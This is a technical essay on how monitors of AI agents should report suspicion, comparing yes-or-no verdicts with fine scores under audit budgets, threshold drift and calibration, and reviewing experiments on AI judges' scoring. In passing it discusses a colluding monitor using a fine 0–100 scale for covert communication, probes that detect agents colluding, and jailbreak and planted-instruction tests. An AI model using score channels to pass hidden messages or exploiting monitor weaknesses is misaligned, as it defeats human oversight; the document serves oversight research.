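The case for a verdict depends on a well-placed threshold, and the catch rate falls quickly on either side. Moving the threshold from 2.07 to 2.0 lowers the catch from 9.4 to 8.4. It falls to 4.1 at a threshold of 1.5 and to 6.4 at 2.5. Thresholds can easily be this far off when bad actions are rare or the mix of work changes. A full ranking needs no threshold in advance, since auditors stop when their time runs out.

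Audit budgets can also change, since an auditor may be ill or an incident may justify extra checks. The table compares the full ranking with a verdict whose threshold suits 200 audits.

| Audits | Caught with the full ranking | Caught with the verdict set for 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 400 | 11.9 | 9.6 |

With 100 audits, the auditors can check only a random half of the flags. With 400, they check every flag and use the other 200 audits almost at random, which catches only 0.2 more bad actions. More traffic has the same effect as a smaller budget. If the monitored model performs 20,000 actions one day, 40 of them bad, and the budget stays at 200, auditing by the full ranking catches 14.5 bad actions and auditing by the verdict still catches 9.4. Overseers could move the verdict's threshold whenever the budget or traffic changed, but they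 would have to do so before the monitor reported, or have it score everything again.

Auditors may also need to deal with the most suspicious cases first, for example when a bad action keeps doing damage until somebody stops it. A verdict and a full ranking then lead to the same 200 audits by the end of the day, but in a different order. In the first 50 audits, the full ranking finds 5.4 bad actions and the verdict finds 2.4 (first row of the table). This comparison assumes auditors want the likeliest cases first. A suspicion score does not measure how much harm an action would do, so a very suspicious but trivial action could be audited before a less suspicious one that might be disastrous.

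The advantage of fine scores is particularly clear when several monitors review the same action. Suppose two monitors, each as good as the one in the example, make independent errors. If both report their full scores, auditors can add the scores and check the 200 actions with the highest sums, which catches 15.4 bad actions. If each monitor instead reports only a verdict, with its threshold at 2.07, about 8 actions get two flags and 384 get one. The auditors then check all 8 and a random half of the 384, and catch 9.4 bad actions, no more than with a single monitor.

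The two verdicts work better if each monitor's threshold is about 1.1. About 200 actions then get two flags, and 13.4 of them are bad. But 1.1 would be a very poor threshold for either monitor alone, so whoever sets the thresholds has to know how the auditors will combine the verdicts. Even with these thresholds, the auditors catch 2.0 fewer bad actions than they would using the full scores. The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic, because two monitors with similar training are likely to make many of the same mistakes. The second monitor would then add less, whatever scale the scores use.

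Mohsin and Rahman's monitors depend on numerical scores for a similar reason. They score every agent on a committee and combine the scores into one value for the group, for instance by taking the highest score or by comparing the average for each possible set of suspects with the average for everyone else. These methods would have little to compare if the monitors gave only a verdict on each agent.

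### Cox's grouping problem and the auditors' problem

Statisticians have long warned against cutting a continuous measurement into groups. *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019) says that the loss of information is greatest with two groups, and criticizes analysts who think an "optimal" place to cut can make up for it. This advice is consistent with the equivalence of a verdict and a full ranking, because it concerns a different task. Someone studying how blood pressure affects the risk of a stroke needs to know how the risk changes over the whole range, while auditors need only a list of 200 actions.

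*Note on Grouping* (Cox, 1957) is the classic treatment of how to condense a set of observations into a few groups while losing as little information as possible. It gives numerical recommendations for normally distributed observations. The usual way to measure the loss is to replace each observation with its group's average, which removes the differences within each group. The information kept is the variance of these averages as a share of the original variance.

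Splitting a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at its mean gives two equal halves. The upper half averages 0.80 and the lower half averages −0.80. If each score is replaced by its group's average, the variance is 0.80², or 0.64, so two groups keep 64% of the original variance.

Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, solved the problem for larger numbers of groups while working out how to send a continuous signal with a limited number of values and as little error as possible. In his solution, which engineers now call the Lloyd–Max quantizer, each reported value must be the average of the signals it stands for, and each threshold must lie halfway between the reported values on either side. No simple formula satisfies both conditions for three or more levels, so Max had a computer search for the thresholds. Eubank (1982), in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification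 and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, showed that this problem is equivalent to Cox's, because the loss Cox wanted to minimize is proportional to the variance within the groups.

According to Max's figures, grouping scores into two, three, four, five or six levels keeps about 64%, 81%, 88%, 92% or 94% of the variance, respectively. When there are already many levels, doubling their number cuts the loss to about a quarter. By this measure, five or six levels are nearly as good as a continuous score, but how much the monitor catches also depends on the thresholds between levels. The table applies Max's thresholds to the 10,000 actions in the example, whose scores are very close to a normal distribution because almost all of the actions are harmless.

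| Levels | Variance kept | Highest threshold | Bad actions caught in 200 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.98 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.24 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 94% | 1.45 | 3.8 |
| 11 | 98% | 2.06 | 9.2 |
| 2, divided at 2.07 | 12% | 2.07 | 9.4 |

Grouping suspicion scores into six levels keeps 94% of their variance but catches fewer than half as many bad actions as a verdict that keeps only 12%. Eleven levels do well only because the highest threshold happens to fall at 2.06, almost exactly the score at which the audit budget runs out.

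Max's method puts thresholds where they reduce the average error over all actions, and most actions have scores near 0. An approximation in Eubank's paper implies that when there are many levels, only about 12% of the thresholds fall among the top 2% of actions. The rest separate harmless actions from even more harmless ones. Confusing a score of −0.5 with a score of 0.5 doesn't matter to auditors, because they won't audit either action, but confusing 1.8 with 2.3 can make them miss a bad action. *State-of-the-art in selection of variables* mentions a similar exception to its own advice, citing arguments for grouping when researchers care most about predictions at very small or very large values.

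Cox's percentages still apply to some of what overseers might want from a monitor. Hung and Kshirsagar (1984) point out in *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power* that the same expression had appeared in four separate lines of research, including work on estimating an average and on testing for a trend. One such use would be checking whether a new version of the monitored model acts more suspiciously on average than the old one, and five or six levels spread over the whole range would work well for that.

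For audits, the thresholds should be close to the scores at which auditors are likely to stop. Suppose overseers expect to run between 100 and 400 audits a day. In the example, auditors following the full ranking would stop at a score of 2.35 after 100 audits, 2.07 after 200 and 1.76 after 400. With a four-level score that uses those three thresholds, they catch as many bad actions as with the full ranking at each of these audit counts. At counts in between, they have to break ties at random, but they lose little because each group is small and its actions are similar. They catch 8.3 bad actions instead of 8.5 with 150 audits, and 10.6 instead of 10.8 with 300. A four-level score carries at most 2 bits per action. The loss is larger below 100 audits. With 50 audits, auditors catch 3.6 bad actions instead of 5.4, so overseers who cared about the most urgent cases would need a fifth level at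 the top.

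## Thresholds and calibration when bad actions are rare

In the example, the best verdict and the best four-level score both used thresholds that fit that day's scores exactly. Real overseers have to choose thresholds from past scores, and the scores may have changed by the time they use those thresholds.

Overseers can keep the score threshold fixed at one number, such as 2.07. They can instead choose a false-positive rate, such as 1.9%, and set the threshold so that this share of a sample of harmless actions scores above it. Or they can wait for the day's scores and set the threshold to fill the audit budget, which means checking the 200 highest-scoring actions if the budget is 200 audits. The table shows how many actions each method flags when conditions change.

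| Threshold | Flags on the example day | Flags if all scores rise by 0.5 | Flags if 100 actions are bad instead of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score of 2.07 | 200 | about 590 | about 237 |
| False-positive rate of 1.9%, re-set after the rise | 200 | 200 | about 237 |
| Recomputed daily to fill the budget | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If the threshold is set to fill the budget every day, overseers can't use the number of flags to notice that something has changed. The jump from 200 flags to 237 in the last column is more than chance usually produces, but they would not see it if the threshold always yielded 200 flags. Such a threshold also can't be set until the day's scores are in, which is too late for an action that should be stopped at once.

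### When the scores drift

Suppose an update to the monitor raises every score by 0.5 and the verdict's threshold stays at 2.07. The monitor then flags about 590 actions, 13.3 of them bad. The auditors can check only 200 of these, chosen at random, so they catch about 4.5 bad actions. If the monitor reports fine scores instead, the auditors can sort by score and still catch 9.4, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. If the update lowers every score by 0.5, the verdict flags only 56 actions, and the auditors catch only 5.9 bad ones.

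Sorting does not help if the update makes the monitor worse at distinguishing bad actions from harmless ones. If only the harmless actions' scores rise by 0.5, auditing by the full ranking catches 5.7 bad actions instead of 9.4, and no threshold can recover the difference.

Both kinds of change occur in practice. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced each probe's underlying language model with a later version while keeping the probes and thresholds fixed. In 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled ten times and fell by more than half once. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which on 10,000 harmless actions would mean about 1,500 false alarms instead of 100. In the comparison where the rate fell by more than half, the share of harmful prompts caught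 dropped from 74% to 37%. The AUC never moved by more than 0.0058, so checking only the AUC would not have revealed these changes.

Most of this drift resembled the example. In 77% of the later tests where the false-positive rate had clearly moved, changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores accounted for the new rate to within a factor of 1.5. The drift was also easy to correct. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and reset the threshold, which required no new labels. In the nine comparisons of their first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

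*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found more damage to the ranking itself. Fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples) lowered the typical probe's AUC by 0.04 to 0.06, while quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely) lowered it by less than 0.01. Across all updates, the share of cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on what the probe was meant to detect. Duan could repair the rankings by mapping the updated model's activations back onto the old ones. But when Shire and Kim tried a similar repair, one of their two ways of fitting the map left the false-positive rate well off target every time, so a repaired ranking still needs a new threshold.

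### How many actions a threshold rests on

Even if nothing drifts, a threshold set from a small sample will be somewhat wrong. Suppose overseers set the threshold to flag the top 2% of 500 past actions, so that its position depends on about ten of them. If a few of those happened to score unusually high, the threshold will be too high from then on. The number of flags on the next day's 10,000 actions has a standard deviation of about 63 around a mean of 200, compared with 14 when the threshold is exactly right.

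In the example, this error typically makes the auditors catch one or two fewer bad actions a day. A threshold one standard deviation too strict flags 137 actions, and the auditors catch 8.3 bad ones. A threshold one standard deviation too lax flags 263, and they catch 7.9.

A threshold's precision depends on how many sampled actions lie above it, so rarer flags need larger samples. *FARE* (2026), a paper on catching image services that secretly switch generators, calculates that a threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate from 10,000 harmless cases will have a true rate between 0.048% and 0.171% in 95% of samples. Only ten of those cases lie above the threshold, so its relative error is about the same as when ten of 500 do. Engineers who test speaker recognition use Doddington's Rule of 30, which *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013) marks on its graphs. It says that after 30 errors, one can be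 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. Getting 30 actions above a top-2% threshold takes a sample of 1,500.

A guarantee against too many false alarms requires fewer cases, but it can set the threshold too high to guide audits. Overseers could put the threshold just above the highest score in a harmless sample. The true false-positive rate would then exceed 1% only if all the sampled cases had missed the top 1% of harmless scores. With 299 independent cases, the chance of that is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives 299 as the minimum number of cases for a 1% target. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies the same formula to monitors of AI agents and gets a minimum of 59 cases for a 5% target. But a threshold above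 the highest of 299 scores flags only one harmless action in 300 on average, or 33 a day in the example. That may suit a system that blocks actions automatically, but auditors with time for 200 checks would have no guidance on how to use most of them.

The cases also have to be independent. If actions within a task resemble one another, overseers may learn little more from 500 actions across 50 tasks than from 50 independent ones. Overseers must also decide whether the target applies to actions or tasks. Gao calculates that if each of ten actions in a harmless task has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of such tasks will have at least one.

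Chance errors of the expected size occur in practice. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents*, a 2026 paper on hidden marks in AI output, split its data at random 20 times and each time set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. The actual rate ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. With 200 cases for setting the threshold and 800 for testing it, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

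Other misses are too large to be due to chance. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which agents meet planted instructions, but the actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. If the test cases had been like the calibration cases, the probability of as many false alarms as in the 18.7% result would have been about 0.2%. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found a larger gap. A threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models later flagged 8% of one model's replies and 36% of the other's when the requests and source formats were new. Zero alarms in 192 replies is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so the new requests and formats must account for most of the rise.

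Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, examined this problem in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on a curated set of ordinary instructions. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, one detector's false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it read. An equally large sample of real prompts gave a better threshold, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. For overseers, a recent sample of the monitored model's own work is therefore more useful than a larger sample of something else. They can collect one easily because, when only one action in 500 is bad, a random day's work is almost entirely harmless.

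### Calibration and the ties it creates

An auditor can't tell from a score of 7 how likely an action is to be bad. Calibration adjusts scores to match the observed frequency of bad actions, so that about 3% of the actions with a calibrated score of 3% are bad. This makes scores easier to interpret, but it does not make a monitor better at finding bad actions. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, give the example of a city where it rains every other day. A forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. In the audit example, a monitor that gave each of the 10,000 actions a 0.2% chance of being bad would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would rank them all equally.

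The table applies three common methods to invented results from 1,000 past actions at each of six scores.

| Raw score | Bad actions per 1,000 | Platt scaling | Histogram binning, two scores per bin | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 12 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 10 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 9 | 30 | 2.8% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
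| 10 | 50 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the results. The curve rises everywhere, so the six scores keep their order and remain distinct. *Beyond ECE* (2026) notes that any strictly increasing adjustment leaves the AUC unchanged. The catch rate doesn't change either, provided nobody rounds the adjusted scores.

Histogram binning sorts the scores into fixed bins and gives each bin its observed rate of bad actions. Here it turns six levels into three. Berta and colleagues warn that fixed bins adapt very poorly to skewed scores, and suspicion scores are extremely skewed when nearly all actions are harmless.

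Isotonic regression is the usual way to remove dents in the ROC curve. It merges neighbouring scores only where their observed rates of bad actions are out of order, and assigns them their average rate. In the table, actions scored 8 were bad slightly less often than those scored 7, so both scores get a rate of 1.1%. Berta and colleagues prove that the resulting ROC curve is the convex hull of the original, so this merging cannot lower the AUC on the data used for the fit.

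Giving the 7s and 8s the same calibrated figure can worsen the audit ranking on later data. The 7s had twelve bad actions and the 8s had ten, but a difference that small could easily be chance, and the 8s may really be worse. Such accidents are common when bad actions are rare, because each level's rate depends on a handful of cases. If the audit budget runs out among the 7s and 8s, the auditors then choose at random between actions that the raw score would have separated. They can avoid this by using the calibrated figure to judge how serious a case is and the raw score to break ties.

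All three methods also need actions already known to be harmless or bad. In the audit example, auditors examine 200 actions a day, nearly all from the top of the ranking. To learn how often lower-scored actions are bad, they would have to audit a random sample, in which only about one action in 500 is bad. Resetting a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate is much easier because it needs only harmless actions.

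### The rare-event trap

If a monitor's suspicion levels are set at every ten percentage points of calibrated probability, most of them won't be useful, because bad actions are too rare. Weather forecasters usually work with steps of 10%, as Berta and colleagues mention, but rain is common enough for most of those steps to be useful.

In the audit example, an action's probability of being bad follows directly from its score. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds are 20 to 9,980. The two normal distributions then give

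log-odds = 2 × score − 8.21,

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that the action is bad divided by the probability that it is harmless. A score of 2.07, where the auditors stop, corresponds to a probability of only 1.7%. To reach 10%, an action needs a score of 3.01, and about 16 of the 10,000 actions score that high. The other 9,984 all fall in the lowest of the ten bins. Auditors check the 16, find 3.1 bad actions, and spend their remaining 184 audits at random on everything else, for a total of 3.4. Four well-placed levels catch 9.2.

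A threshold at 50%, a common default, would flag about one action every two days, yet it makes the fewest errors. *t-EER* (2023), a paper on voice and other biometric checks, gives the general rule that calling a case positive reduces total errors only if the evidence outweighs the initial odds against it, here 499 to 1. Flagging nothing produces 20 errors in 10,000 actions, while the verdict at 2.07 produces about 200, almost all false alarms. But the verdict catches 9.4 bad actions, and its false alarms use only audits that people had time for.

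*RAID*, a 2024 benchmark, tested detectors of machine-written text at common default thresholds. The neural detectors often flagged more than 10% of human writing, and always at least 1%.

Log-odds bins avoid the crowding at the bottom. Suppose nine boundaries divide the scale into ten levels, running from odds of 1 to 10,000 up to even odds, each about 3.2 times the last. Three of them, at odds of 1 to 100, 1 to 32 and 1 to 10, are fairly close to where the auditors stop. If bad actions became ten times rarer, every action would drop about two levels, but the boundaries would still separate nearly the same actions.

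Quantile bins each hold a chosen share of the actions, so they need no probabilities. Ten equal bins are a poor choice because the top one holds 1,000 actions and the auditors can check only a fifth of them. Bins for the top 1%, 2% and 4% work much better. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes a related scale for security software, based only on harmless cases. It converts each raw score to the false-positive rate that a threshold at that score would give, with fixed points at rates a factor of ten apart. The conversion is refitted for each new release, so a customer who acts at a 0.1% false-positive rate can keep the same setting.

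The next table compares these scales on the example day, before and after all raw scores rise by 0.5 with the boundaries unchanged.

| Scale | Bad actions caught in 200 audits | Caught after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal steps of probability | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Ten groups of equal size | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Five levels, divided at false-positive rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Ten levels, evenly spaced in log-odds | 8.8 | 8.8 |
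| Four levels, divided at scores of 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Four levels, for the top 1%, 2% and 4% | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Verdict for the top 2% | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Full ranking | 9.4 | 9.4 |

The scale with equal steps of probability improves after the rise only by luck, because the drift moves its lowest boundary closer to where the auditors stop. Among the better scales, those fitted most closely to the budget lose the most. The scale with ten log-odds levels catches slightly less on an ordinary day but does no worse after the rise, because another boundary takes the place of the one that drifted away. However, it can carry up to 3.3 bits of hidden communication per answer, against 2 for four levels and 1 for a verdict. Overseers who can reset their thresholds promptly have less reason to accept that extra capacity.

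### Measured points and fitted curves

The audit example assumes normal distributions, so a catch rate can be calculated at any false-positive rate. Tests of real monitors give only a few points on the curve, and the catch rates at those points are often lower than the AUC suggests. Gao tested a monitor for high-stakes requests that had an AUC of 0.96 but caught 64% of them at a threshold certified for 5% false alarms. At its 5% threshold in AgentDojo, a monitor with an AUC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Tehabsim and colleagues found that at a 1% false-positive target, no detector that used a model's internals caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average, although the AUCs reached 0.96.

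Someone who needs the catch rate at 0.1% may have measurements only at 5% and 10%. A common approach is to fit a curve and extend it. As *Automatic Environmental Sound Recognition* (2016) describes, engineers plot error rates on axes scaled to the normal distribution because curves from normally distributed scores become straight lines there. These lines are easy to extend, but small errors grow quickly as they are extended.

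In the audit example, the monitor flags 14% of bad actions at a 0.1% false-positive rate, 64% at 5% and 76% at 10%. Suppose a test with about 100 bad actions got the 5% figure right but measured 72% or 80% at 10%, as could easily happen by chance. Extending the line through the two measured points to 0.1% would then predict 29% or 6% instead of 14%.

The curve may also have the wrong shape. For one type of jailbreak, a detector tested by Tehabsim and colleagues had an AUC of 0.94. A normal curve with that AUC would put the catch rate at 73% when 5.4% of harmless prompts raise an alarm. The measured catch rate was 11%, and it rose to 100% when 7.6% of harmless prompts raised an alarm. The attack prompts had nearly identical scores, just below the stricter threshold.

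Extrapolation can also be too pessimistic. The best probe that Mohsin and Rahman trained on instructed agents caught 86% of attempted collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate, though it mostly detected that an agent had been told to collude. A normal curve through that point predicts that the probe would catch 62% at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. On a larger set of honest episodes, they measured 70%, with a 95% interval from 65% to 76%. But 0.1% of their 3,894 honest episodes is only four false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 0.03% and 0.2%.

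More flexible curves still depend on their assumptions. In simulations for *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026), one method with an unsuitable assumption underestimated the curve at low false-positive rates, while another underestimated it at high ones. Gao does not extrapolate, and sets no threshold when there are too few cases to support one. One of the four tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% target.

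Auditors who check 2% of actions can avoid the problem of measuring very low false-positive rates, since their cutoff lies between the 1% and 5% rates that researchers often measure. In a busier system with 200 audits for a million actions, the cutoff would be near 0.02%. By the Rule of 30, measuring a false-positive rate that low would take about 150,000 harmless actions.

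## Experiments: how finely AI judges can score

In the audit example, the monitor had a finely graded internal score. Most experiments on how finely real language models can score have studied AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' work, for instance by giving a chatbot's reply a mark out of 10. Researchers have compared the judges' marks with people's, and with the marks the same judge gives on a second try.

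### How many values models use

A model that can answer with any whole number from 0 to 100 typically uses about 20 of the 101 values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models 3,136 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them state their confidence in each answer on that scale. Every model relied on a few round numbers. The table shows four of the six models.

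| Model | Most frequent value | Share of answers with the three most frequent values | Different values used | Entropy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42% of answers) | 85% | 21 | 1.42 bits |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 28 | 1.88 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 17 | 0.95 bits |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 15 | 1.01 bits |

A 101-level answer can carry up to 6.66 bits, but none of these models' answers carried more than 1.88 bits, less than the 2 bits a four-level score can hold. An honest monitor that scored like this would leave most of a 0–100 scale unused, while a colluding monitor could use the full scale to communicate covertly.

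Although the models used few confidence values, these still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.88. But the models gave their most common value partly by default. When Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100, its answer was right 79% of the time.

Dai and Wang also tried shorter scales. They measured how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to what the model's accuracy allowed, with 1 as the ideal. GPT-5.2 reached 0.84 on the 0–5 scale, 0.90 on 0–10, 0.95 on 0–20, 0.91 on 0–50 and 0.92 on 0–100. Every model did better on 0–20 than on 0–100, so extra levels can go unused and can also make the separation slightly worse.

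The advantage of 0–20 over the shortest scales may be partly an artefact of a better-placed threshold. The measure splits answers into high and low confidence at 90% or 95% of the range, and only one value on a 0–5 or 0–10 scale lies above 90%, compared with two on a 0–20 scale. The models were also judging their own answers, which is a different task from judging someone else's work.

### Numeric range and number of levels

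*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known result on grading scales, which is easy to misread as evidence for using few levels. Twelve graduate students and six language models each scored the same 150 items three times, once on each of the scales 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came in equal numbers from six collections, which covered qualities such as the similarity of two sentences, the toxicity of a statement and the quality of a summary. Li and colleagues then compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average, using a measure on which 1 means identical scores.

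| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The raters could use fractions on all three scales, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100. The study therefore varied the numeric range without fixing the number of levels. The results are also evidence against an effect of fineness, because agreement was lower on the 0–10 scale than on the 0–5 scale, then rose again on the 0–100 scale.

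The gap of 0.013 between 0–5 and 0–100 is small compared with other sources of variation. Li and colleagues repeated the test at several temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. Gemini's agreement with people on the 0–100 scale was 0.704 at one temperature and 0.784 at another. The best range was 0–100 for sentence similarity but 0–10 for replies to open-ended chatbot questions.

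The same model also scored the same items on three different ranges. Agreement between the three sets of scores averaged 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for chatbot replies, where it fell to 0.48 for Mistral-7B, the smallest model. So when the criterion is vague, changing the range changes which items score highly, as well as the scores themselves. Overseers who switch a monitor from 0–10 to 0–100 should test its ranking again.

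### The probabilities behind a printed score

Before a language model prints a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a number or a piece of one). Usually the system prints the most likely score and discards the other probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one reply a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another reply a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 4. Both replies receive a 7, but their average scores, weighted by probability, are 7.4 and 5.8.

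Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether those averages contain useful information. Their judges were GPT-4o and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. The test used pairs of replies in which one was known to be better, and a judge earned a full point for favouring that one and half a point for a tie. Averaging over the token probabilities beat taking the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

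When the judges scored each reply separately from 1 to 9 without explaining themselves, using the average score instead of the most likely one raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the larger collection from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Ties account for nearly all of this gain. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and a tie counts as 50% accuracy. In those pairs, the average favoured the better reply 72% of the time. This gain of 22 points on 17% of the pairs adds 3.7 points overall. In pairs without a tie, the two methods were about equally accurate.

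The obvious remedy for ties is a longer scale, so Wang, Zhang and Choi tried 99 levels as well.

| Judge | How they read the score | Ties with 9 levels | Ties with 99 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Most likely score | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Average, rounded to the nearest level | 16% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Most likely score | 35% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average, rounded to the nearest level | 26% | 7% |

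GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often when the scale had eleven times as many levels, partly because the model tends to choose round numbers. In one 99-level test, it assigned an average probability of 3.6% to each multiple of five and 0.2% to each of the numbers next to them. A 1–99 scale has only 19 multiples of five, so in practice the printed score has far fewer levels than the prompt allows. An average score can fall between round numbers, which is why rounding it to 99 levels left so few ties.

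In these tests, the extra detail came from averaging the judge's probabilities. With averaging, lengthening the scale from nine levels to 99 did not improve accuracy further. Llama's accuracy stayed at 79.3%, and GPT-4o's fell from 88.0% to 86.7%. Part of GPT-4o's drop may be due to OpenAI's interface, which returned only the 20 most likely tokens and so left out about a tenth of the probability on the 99-level scale.

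### Why written reasoning narrows the scores

Many developers ask a judge to explain itself before it gives a score. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this made the score probabilities much more concentrated. On the larger collection, the standard deviation of the probabilities fell from 10.3% of the scale to 3.9% for GPT-4o, and from 10.1% to 6.0% for Llama.

Before a model writes anything, its probability may be split between a 4 and a 7, because its explanation could focus on a reply's factual error or on its clear structure. Once it has written a paragraph about the error, the score has to fit that paragraph, and nearly all the probability moves to 4. The average is then close to the most likely score, so averaging helps less. With explanations, averaging improved Llama's accuracy by 3.1 points, from 69.6% to 72.7%, compared with 7.1 points without them.

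Averaging the judge's scores over different explanations should recover some of the lost spread, but it requires running the judge many times. Explanations also have benefits that a score's spread does not measure. When Llama compared two replies directly, it was right 74.2% of the time with an explanation and 68.6% without. A monitor looking for a subtle flaw in a program may need to reason through the code to notice it, but Wang, Zhang and Choi tested only brief explanations, with one prompt for each kind of task.

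Leaving out a monitor's explanation can save capacity, but it can also change the monitor's answers. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compares several ways of instructing the judge in Arena-Hard, a test of chatbots. When the judge was asked for the label alone, the share of prompts with a changed outcome was 28.2 percentage points higher than in an unchanged rerun. That figure does not show which answers were better, so overseers would have to check the catch rate with and without explanations.

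### TrustJudge and the two causes of its gain

An AI judge may give one reply a higher score than another, then prefer the other when it sees them side by side. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reduces these contradictions by combining a longer scale with averaging. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-70B contradicted itself this way on 23.32% of pairs. Under TrustJudge, the judge scores each reply out of 100, and the possible scores are averaged, weighted by their token probabilities, and converted back to the original range. Together with a similar use of probabilities in the side-by-side comparisons, this cut the contradictions to 14.89%.

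A separate test of the scoring changes alone shows how much each contributed.

| Judge | Five-point scores | With averaging | With averaging and 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 26.10% | 24.54% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 17.08% | 17.94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.35% | 24.03% | 22.10% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 25.50% | 24.01% |

All of Llama-3.1-70B's improvement came from averaging, and its contradictions rose slightly when the scale grew to 100 points. The other three judges also benefited from the longer scale, which reduced their contradictions by 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points. Long scales did better here than in Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiments, though the starting scale here was also coarser, with five levels rather than nine.

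The measure favors any method that avoids ties. If two replies both score 4 and the judge prefers one of them side by side, *TrustJudge* counts a contradiction. Breaking every such tie at random would remove about half of these contradictions without adding any information. The method's advantage looks smaller when scores are compared with reference scores that people had reviewed. For Llama-3.1-70B, TrustJudge's score was closer to the reference than the ordinary score was in 52% of cases on the 5-point scale and 55% on the 100-point scale.

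Dai and Wang's results confirm that newer models still favour round numbers. But the tie rates and the gains from averaging were measured on GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and a stronger judge might benefit less.

### A yes-or-no question can produce a fine score

Averaging works even on a scale with two levels. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the average is the probability of "yes". Suppose a monitor outputs "no" for three actions, and the recorded probabilities of "yes" are 1%, 20% and 45%. The actions can be ranked by these probabilities even though their printed verdicts are the same.

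Wang, Zhang and Choi came close to testing this when they asked judges which of two replies was better. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the replies, because judges tend to favour one position. In one version the judge had to pick one reply. Other versions allowed a tie, or distinguished slight preferences from strong ones.

| Permitted answers | GPT-4o, no explanation | Llama-3.1-8B, with explanation |
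|---|---|---|
| Two | 90.5% | 74.2% |
| Three | 90.4% | 73.2% |
| Five | 89.5% | 70.0% |

These accuracies use the recorded probabilities, and the two-answer version did at least as well as the longer ones. With printed answers alone, the two-answer version scored 89.7% for GPT-4o and 68.9% for Llama. Much of Llama's gain from using probabilities came from questions on which its two runs contradicted each other, because the printed answers then cancel out but the probabilities still show which preference was stronger.

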